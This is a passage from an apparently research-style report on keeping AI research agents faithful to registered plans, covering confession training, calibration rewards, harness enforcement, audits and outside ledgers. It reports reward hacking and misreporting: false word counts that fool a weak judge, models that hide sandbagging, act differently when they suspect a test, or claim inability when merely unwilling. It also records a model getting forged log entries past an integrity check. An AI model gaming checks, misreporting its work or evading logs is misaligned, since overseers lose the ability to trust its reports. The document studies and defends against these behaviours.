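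The team tested the models on P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks based on published economics and biology papers and on teaching material in biostatistics. The table shows results for the harder half, with one attempt per task.

| Model | Right conclusion | Right conclusion and p-value close to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| The 14-billion model before training | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B, the trained version | 65.8% | 33.0% |
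| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% | 30.5% |

On the easier half, GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion 92.9% of the time, compared with 87.4% for Fisher-R1-14B, and OpenAI has since released several stronger models. Much of the gain from training came from finishing more analyses. In one set of runs by the 7-billion-parameter model, training cut operational failures from 185 to 36, but wrong choices of method fell only from 50 to 29.

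P-Bench gives the agent one hypothesis and a fixed 5% threshold. It doesn't test whether the agent corrects for multiple comparisons, so it doesn't show what Fisher-R1 would do with twenty possible analyses and a free choice of which to report. The training also teaches the model to explore the data in detail before it selects a method. That is sensible when a program can check the p-value, but in a real project it lets the agent choose the method by its result. A laboratory could use such an agent to write the analysis plan from simulated or pilot data, before the confirmatory data exist.

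### Training for honest probabilities

The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs nothing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence *q* as well, and subtracts the Brier score:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)², with *c* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

An obvious worry is that the model will give answers it knows to be wrong, with zero confidence, to avoid the penalty. But if an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the best report is *q* = *p*, and the expected reward is then

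*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, while a deliberately wrong one earns 0. The model therefore does best by finding the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence.

This depends on the scoring rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities but brings the problem back because its penalty has no limit. With that score, the same 60% answer would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, so the deliberately wrong answer would score higher.

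Rewarding calibration alone is worse still. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained only on the Brier score learned to give wrong answers and report almost no confidence in them. Its accuracy was practically zero, but its Brier score was a nearly perfect 0.0001. With correctness added to the reward, the same model answered 63% of one set of questions correctly and 42% of another.

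Several teams have trained models to forecast real events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used a 14-billion-parameter model that gives one probability for each question about a future event, with the negative Brier score as its reward. The paper considers two penalties for a missing or unreadable forecast, 1 and 0.25. In a prediction log, even the 0.25 penalty would remove the incentive to leave entries blank, because an honest forecaster never expects to lose more than that by answering.

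A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), reports that one 14-billion-parameter model trained with such scores matched the accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. A newer method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning. In most of this work, researchers give the model its questions, but a research agent chooses its own. If the agent is trained on experiments it chose, a reward of *p*² will favour predictable ones, so developers who train an agent on its logs should use experiments that someone else picked.

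### Training agents to admit departures

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a way to train a model to report when it has broken its instructions. After the model answers, a system message asks for a "confession", a separate report that lists the instructions the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and names any doubts or hard judgement calls. A second model scores the confession only for honesty. According to OpenAI, that score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model's reward does not fall if it admits that it cheated.

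OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases. That percentage includes cases in which it behaved well. If it had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of those breaches.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can usually score more easily with the second judge by being honest than by fooling it. On a hard programming task, a model may have a 10% chance of writing a correct solution and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so training favours the trick. When it confesses, it can point to the trick, which is easy to write down and verify. As long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time, honesty scores better than a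 lie that works half the time.

One experiment used a deliberately weak judge that couldn't count words well. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to print "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge increasingly accepted these false counts. The same judge scored the model's confessions of its failures, yet the confessions became more accurate during training, and the model eventually confessed to nearly all its failures.

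Confessions should work well for agents that report conclusions they know to be flawed, as some did in Fei and colleagues' runs, because such agents already know what to confess. They would help less with Claude Fable 5's missing experiments, because its own checker had reported to it that everything had run. OpenAI found that confessions fail mostly when the model is confused or hasn't noticed a mistake. Their fixed format also limits them, since a model may answer every question on the form honestly and still leave out a problem the form doesn't cover. A form for research should therefore include direct questions about how many analyses the agent ran, which ones it left out, and what it had seen before it chose its main measure.

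Barak and colleagues think a confession may benefit from the model's access to its own earlier processing, including reasoning it never put into words. Compaction destroys most of that. A research agent should therefore probably confess at the end of each session, before the harness shortens the context, and store the report in the append-only log.

Confession training doesn't teach an agent to keep its commitments, because an agent that cheats and then confesses is rewarded for both. A developer who wants to punish departures from those commitments can use the harness's record rather than the confession, which would again give the agent a reason to lie. The same problem arises more slowly if a laboratory rejects papers because of what the agent confessed and then trains the next model to get papers accepted.

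OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept, with limited computation and data. In a later analysis by Barak and colleagues, training made the model's admissions more explicit on most tests but appeared to make them worse on one test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In most of those cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not admit doing so to avoid a consequence of scoring well.

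### What developers ask for in writing

AI companies also publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, and use them in training. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to avoid motivated reasoning when it meets obstacles in a long task, such as a failed test or a refused permission. This includes reasoning towards cheating, or towards conclusions that would let it finish some version of the task. Anthropic also asks Claude to be especially careful before it decides that a rule doesn't apply. Claude may report that it sees no way to do the task as specified, and Anthropic much prefers this to Claude getting around a standard or safeguard.

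Permission to report that a task is impossible is valuable for an agent that has to deliver a paper, as long as the report is true. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* describes Claude models that said they couldn't do something when they were unwilling to. A laboratory should ask an agent that reports an impossible task to list what it tried, and check the list against the log.

OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, around five values on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* treats one of them, faithfulness to human intent, as the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty and transparency as meaning that the model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is unsure of.

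According to passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI wants its models to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, and warns that a model that follows instructions "only literally" fails in cases nobody anticipated. But the model must not act on its own guess about what the person would want after more thought. It should raise the problem and let them decide. A research agent that finds a flaw in its plan should therefore propose an amendment instead of silently following or changing the plan.

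Two other passages close loopholes. One bars a model from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step, which would cover an agent that asks a subagent to look at the holdout data. Under the other, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task looks like a simulation, a training run or an evaluation. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI should have written "all the effects" rather than only side effects. He also thinks many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

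Models only partly follow written guidance. OpenAI measured compliance with an earlier version of the Spec at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), adds that OpenAI doesn't think its current models fully meet the new version and is exploring new training methods to help them absorb the principles.

### How the training can go wrong

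If a developer gives an agent one point for each commitment it keeps, training will push the agent towards vague plans, because it will sometimes break a commitment like "run 40 pairs, then stop" but can never break one like "investigate the method thoroughly". No experiment seems to have measured this directly. The nearest case is the model trained on the Brier score alone, which got an excellent score by making its task trivial.

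A harness can reject vague commitments by accepting only those that a program can mark as kept or broken. This rule would still accept "run at least one pair", which is precise but nearly worthless. Training therefore has to reward what the plan achieves as well as whether the agent keeps it, just as the calibration reward needed a term for correct answers. Alternatively, the laboratory can write the plan and train the agent only to keep it.

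Training may also teach an agent to comply only where it is graded. The false word counts in OpenAI's experiment are a small example. An agent that loses points for departing from a registered plan could try the experiment outside the harness before registering a plan, and the record would still show perfect compliance. So rewarding agreement with the record is safe only if the agent can't run unrecorded experiments.

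Long projects make this worse, because developers mostly train and test on shorter ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that, during limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. An agent might also keep its commitments only when it suspects it is being tested, which would make its reliability hard to check.

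The opposite danger is an agent that keeps a bad plan. If every departure from the plan loses points, an agent that finds a bug at the third pair will learn to run the other 37 anyway. The developer could plant real faults in some training projects and merely disappointing results in others. The agent should stop and file a dated amendment when it finds a fault, but carry on when a result is only disappointing. If the two kinds of project are equally common, an agent that always keeps the plan will be right half the time, and so will one that always amends it, so an agent can do better only by telling faults from disappointing results. The developer needs to label the projects carefully, because misplaced stop labels made Yang and colleagues' agents give up.

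### Training compared with enforcement

When a program can check a rule, having the harness enforce it is better than training the model to follow it. Enforcement works immediately with any model, and a laboratory can change the rule for its next project by editing a number. Most laboratories also rent their models from a company and have little say in how it trains them. In the coding experiments, having the harness apply the "twice passed" rule would have saved somewhat less than training did, with a similar loss of quality, although the two results come from different sets of runs.

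An enforced stop is also much easier to evaluate, because a laboratory can test it on recordings of old runs. Fine-tuning changes what the agent does throughout a run, so the laboratory must do new runs to test each newly trained model.

Even calibration may not require training. The forecasting survey describes a separate program that adjusts a model's probabilities afterwards and does better than fine-tuning the model to forecast. A laboratory could correct the probabilities in an agent's prediction log this way, provided it also keeps the original numbers.

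Training is useful where no program can apply the rule. A harness can withhold accuracy figures until all 40 pairs finish, but it can't check whether a proposed test follows from the hypothesis, or whether the agent tuned the new method more carefully than the baseline. It can record that someone changed the metric, but not always why. It also has no control over work the agent does elsewhere, such as on a collaborator's machine. In those cases the laboratory depends on the agent's willingness to follow the rule and to admit when it hasn't.

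## Checking whether a commitment was kept

Whatever leads an agent to keep its commitments, the laboratory and the readers of its papers need a way to check that it did. In the running example, a reader of the finished paper has to establish four things before relying on the registered plan.

The agent has to write the plan before it launches any runs. An outside timestamp shows the latest date the agent could have written it, and the launch times in the harness have to be later. The plan must also be specific enough that a checker can name something that would violate it. The project's record has to be complete, including crashed runs and every occasion on which the agent saw a result, and the paper has to match that record.

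The completeness of the record is the hardest to establish, and a gap can make the other checks pass when they should fail. If the record lacks ten pairs that the agent ran before filing the plan, the plan will seem to come first and the paper will match the record.

People seldom compare a paper with its plan, even though this requires only the two documents. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial registry in the previous two years. The paper presents a program that makes the comparison easier. The user chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the main outcome, and the program finds the relevant passages in both documents. A language model then assesses whether they match, and the user sees the passages word for word. Cummins and colleagues argue that asking a chatbot to compare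 everything at once is less reliable, because a model that wrongly finds a difference in the hypotheses is then more likely to find one in the analyses too. They are still evaluating the program's accuracy. Even an accurate comparison would not show whether an agent ran the study five times and reported only the fifth run.

### What an auditor finds in the logs

Luo and colleagues measured how much it helps an auditor to see a project's logs and code as well as its paper. For each fault they had looked for in two AI scientist systems, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged whether the fault was present, using the paper alone in one condition and the paper, logs and code in the other.

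| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faults found, paper alone | Faults found, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% | 76% | 29% |
| Choosing what to report by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% | 67% | 27% |
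| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47% | 78% | 30% |

The paper alone was almost useless, since guessing would be right half the time. The logs and code helped most with test data used in training, presumably because the code shows which data the training program loads. For commitments, the last fault matters most, and the auditor still missed a third of those cases. The auditor received the logs and code together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, and a current one would probably do better.

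The false alarms are a serious problem if most papers are sound. If one paper in ten has a given fault, this auditor would flag about 35 papers in every 100, and only about 8 of those flags would be correct. If the four checks' errors were independent, a clean paper would have about a 77% chance of failing at least one check. The auditor can help decide which papers a person should examine, but it can't establish whether an agent broke its plan.

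The experiment also gave the auditor truthful logs. Luo and colleagues planted some of the faults themselves, and when they put test data into the training set, they changed the logs to show it. An agent whose harness had kept the faulty run out of the logs would have been much harder to catch.

Repeated audits find more defects, but it is hard to know when to stop. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a language model reviewed a series of studies, nearly all of them preregistered with a budget, a stopping rule and conditions for abandoning the study. Eight studies passed after 3 to 11 rounds of review, and the main one after 21. In every case the second-to-last round still produced substantive findings, so a single clean round is weak evidence that no defects remain. The paper warns that the remaining defects will be those that look right to a language model. It also reports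 that a registered spending limit was narrower in the code than in the plan. A checker who compares only the plan and the paper would miss this kind of departure.

### Who wrote the record

The harness usually writes the record of a run. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands, and finds that none keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log of their own, and the other thirteen lack even that. The study left out Claude Code because its source is not public. A language model made these judgements, quoting a file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that keeps a record outsiders can check independently.

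Ding and colleagues describe the Robot Scientist, an early automated laboratory, as auditable by design because it logged its hypotheses and their origins in machine-readable form. Such a log makes checking much easier, but if only the system writes to it, a reader is still relying on the system's own account.

A hash chain doesn't show whether a record is true, because it protects entries only after the harness has written them. Dai and colleagues had one harness write 28 deliberately false records, each sealed with a hash chain, and all 28 passed verification.

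Records can also be wrong by accident. The SWE-agent harness, for example, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the records of 19 of 28 runs lacked tool calls for this reason or because the harness had rejected a call's arguments, and nothing in those records suggested that calls were missing. In a research project, a missing reply could be the one in which the agent asked to see its results early. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of the 365 unaltered records in the study would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

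### Careful readers and altered records

A good enough reader might notice that something is wrong. Dai and colleagues gave the records to three models, and samples of them to people. From the records, the models correctly named the software fault a run was about in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code.

They were much worse at judging whether the record was true. The first four rows of this table come from 115 clean records and an altered copy of each. The last row comes from a later set of runs, so it isn't strictly comparable.

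| Checker | Altered records flagged | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with an outside ledger | 97% (64 of 66) | 0% (0 of 84) |

Gemini caught the most alterations because it readily flagged material whether or not it had been altered. Sonnet 5 was the best of the readers at telling altered material from unaltered, but it still missed half of the alterations. It was no better at detecting large alterations than small ones.

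Missing material was especially hard to detect. Dai and colleagues asked Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek directly whether certain records were faithful, and neither model did better than chance. Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of 14 incomplete records and 5 of 13 honest ones, while DeepSeek rejected 8 of 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones.

The models also overstated how well their answers were supported. For each answer, they had to quote the passages they relied on and mark whether anything besides the agent's own words supported it. The share of answers they marked as corroborated was too high by 18 percentage points for Sonnet 5, 46 for DeepSeek and 55 for Gemini. Between 4% and 15% of the quoted passages weren't in the material. An audit report full of quotations can therefore look better supported than it is.

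### A second writer

Every harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so Dai and colleagues put a separate program at these two points. It records every message to and from the model, every process that starts and every file that changes in a ledger that the harness can't write to. A public service timestamps the latest entry. Another program then compares the ledger with the harness's own record to find entries that appear in only one of them.

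In the strictest test, Dai and colleagues fixed all the comparison rules before the runs began, and the program examined each record separately, as an auditor would. It caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 clean ones, though with a sample that size the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.5%. In 15 of the clean records, it also correctly reported the tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped.

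On an earlier set of records, the program caught 109 of 115 alterations but flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause, and after the researchers extended the exceptions to cover it, only one false alarm remained. A laboratory would have to tune the rules for its own harness on old runs, then stop changing them before the project it wants to check begins.

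The rules can also fail against an opponent that knows them. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules and asked it to get false entries past the check, and 35 of its 100 attempts succeeded. A stricter version of the check, finalized before the last 50 attempts, stopped all 50. It also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

Giving models the ledger along with the record changed their success at naming the fault by two percentage points or less on the main set of runs. Nobody asked the models to use the ledger to look for alterations, but a program already does that well. The ledger needs to hold only about 1.1 times as much data as the records it checks.

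The ledger is only as trustworthy as whoever runs it, which may be the laboratory whose paper is being checked. It can be compared with the copy of each call held by the company that supplies the model. Dai and colleagues retrieved all 708 calls from one set of runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. This safeguard is lost when an AI company does research with its own model, because the company holds both copies. It would have to deposit the ledger's fingerprints with someone else as the project goes along.

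### What the ledger misses

The tests involved five harnesses and coding tasks of at most seven minutes. A research project that runs for days would produce a far longer ledger, but that ledger would also hold both the full context before a compaction and the summary that replaced it. A program could compare the two to check whether "run all 40 pairs" had become "run up to 40 pairs".

The ledger records some events only partially. Its process side records whether a program ended with an error, but not what it printed. If the last output of a run never goes back to the model, the checker can't confirm its content from the ledger. A training job on a rented cluster runs outside the sandbox, so the ledger would contain only the command that submitted it and the figures the agent received. The checker would need the cluster's own records for the rest.

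A ledger also can't show that a statement is true. If the agent writes that it tuned both methods equally, the ledger proves only that the agent wrote this. Someone still has to count the tuning runs and judge whether they were comparable.

The most important gap is work done elsewhere before the agent filed its plan. If a researcher notices the lead in geometry under another account and then suggests geometry to a new agent, the new agent's ledger will be complete and its paper will match the ledger, but readers won't know that someone had already seen how the test would probably turn out.

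A laboratory can narrow this gap by checking its whole GPU bill against its registered projects. It can also make the earlier runs less useful by taking the seeds for the 40 registered pairs from a random number published after the plan, so that nobody can have tried those seeds beforehand. It would also have to hold back some questions, because the earlier runs could still reveal something about the questions they used.

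### An evaluation of commitment-keeping

A laboratory could use an outside record to measure whether rules affect how often agents deviate from their plans. The following design is an illustration, and its deviation rates are invented. The laboratory gives each agent the running example or a similar project and writes the plan itself, so that no agent can look reliable by writing a vague one.

| Arm | What the agent is told | What the harness does |
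|---|---|---|
| No rule | The plan is a suggested starting point | Records the run |
| Stated rule | Follow the plan, and file an amendment before any change | Records the run |
| Enforced rule | The same as under the stated rule | Also withholds accuracy figures until pair 40 and refuses to launch more pairs |

The agent orders each pair from a training service, which actually draws the result from a random number generator. The new method has a true lead of 0.8 points in half of the projects and none in the other half, so the laboratory knows which conclusions are false.

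In half of the projects, the agent learns partway through that it now has enough money for 80 pairs. An agent that keeps to the plan should still stop at 40, while one that follows the budget, as the smaller models did in the question-answering tests, will probably continue past 40.

A program then compares the ledger with the plan. It counts the pairs, checks the seeds and exclusions, and records when the agent first saw an accuracy figure. The main result is the share of runs with at least one undeclared departure. Amendments filed on time are counted separately. Some departures are impossible in the arm where the harness enforces the rule, so comparisons with that arm should use the parts of the plan that the harness leaves to the agent, such as whether the abstract leads with the planned test.

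Suppose 40% of runs depart from the plan without a rule and 20% do so with a stated rule. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level, each arm needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8] / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 80 runs.

Each agent in the shadow evaluations had $3,000 of API credit. At that amount per run, two arms would cost about $480,000 and all three about $720,000. The actual cost might be lower, because the first two agents used less than half of their credit. Smaller effects are much more expensive to detect. Detecting a fall from 40% to 30% would take about 350 runs per arm, or $2.1 million for two arms.

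An accurate checker saves more money than it costs because the laboratory needs fewer runs. If the checker had the detection and false-alarm rates of Luo and colleagues' auditor, true violation rates of 40% and 20% would appear as 49% and 40%, and the laboratory would need about 410 runs per arm instead of 80.

The 80 runs should also cover many projects, because runs of one model on one question tend to resemble one another. If the laboratory ran eight projects ten times each and outcomes within a project had a correlation of 0.3, the 80 runs would provide about as much information as 22 independent ones.

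Counting false conclusions instead of departures from the plan would take even more runs. When there is no real effect, an agent that keeps the plan reaches a false conclusion 5% of the time, compared with 13% for one that secretly tests after every ten pairs. Detecting that difference would take about 200 projects without a real effect in each arm, and this design has 40.

### Cheaper tasks

The simplest way to save money is to use short projects. Each run in Miao and colleagues' experiment on agents with opposite beliefs cost $1.68, so 160 runs at that price would cost about $270. These runs would show whether agents keep to a planned analysis when other analyses are easy to try. But in a 15-minute run, an agent has little invested work to protect and few chances to lose its instructions, so the result may not hold for a six-day project.

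A laboratory could test whether a plan survives being summarised by forcing a compaction every few minutes, so that a short project runs through five or six sessions. This test wouldn't show how an agent behaves after days of failed experiments.

Another option is to run a long project once up to the decision being studied, save its state, and continue from there under each rule. If each half of a run costs $1,500, sharing the first half between two endings costs $4,500 instead of $6,000, and doing this 80 times costs $360,000. Comparing two endings of the same project also removes some of the noise, so the laboratory may need fewer than 80. But the rule can't affect anything before the split. An agent that knew from the start that it had to run all 40 pairs might have spent its first sessions differently.

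Cheap tasks are probably most useful for discarding rules that don't work. If agents ignore a stated rule in a 15-minute project, there is little reason to spend $480,000 testing whether they follow it for six days.

### Agents that suspect a test

Recent models often consider whether they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses. An agent that sticks to its plan in an evaluation might therefore not stick to it in ordinary work.

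The evidence on how knowing about an evaluation affects an agent's behaviour is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations during real use. The tasks were long, and the agents had to decide how to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in real use. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured improved its results substantially, and giving it a false account of the evaluation's purpose made them worse.

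A quick experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. This fell to 7% when the prompt began with the statement that the environment measured agent behaviour. The same statement made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The comparison covers only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

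Developers' own reports don't establish whether awareness of being tested makes a model behave better or worse either. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found this awareness shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but gave little or no estimate of the direction of the effect. A laboratory therefore can't allow for test awareness simply by subtracting a few points from a compliance score.

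Test awareness could bias the evaluation above. The stated rule requires the agent to follow the plan and declare every change, which strongly hints at what the test measures. Agents in that arm might depart from the plan less often because they have guessed the purpose, and the rule would then look more effective than it is in ordinary projects. The training service could also reveal the test if its results look artificial. Test awareness matters much less for the enforced parts of the plan, because an agent can't see withheld accuracy figures whether or not it suspects a test.

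The best check is to run the same ledger and the same comparison program on the laboratory's real projects. If agents depart from the stated rule in 20% of test runs and 35% of real ones, the laboratory should plan around the second figure. The laboratory would run these projects anyway, so it would pay for little more than the checking. But nobody knows the true effects in those projects, so the laboratory could count broken commitments but not false conclusions.
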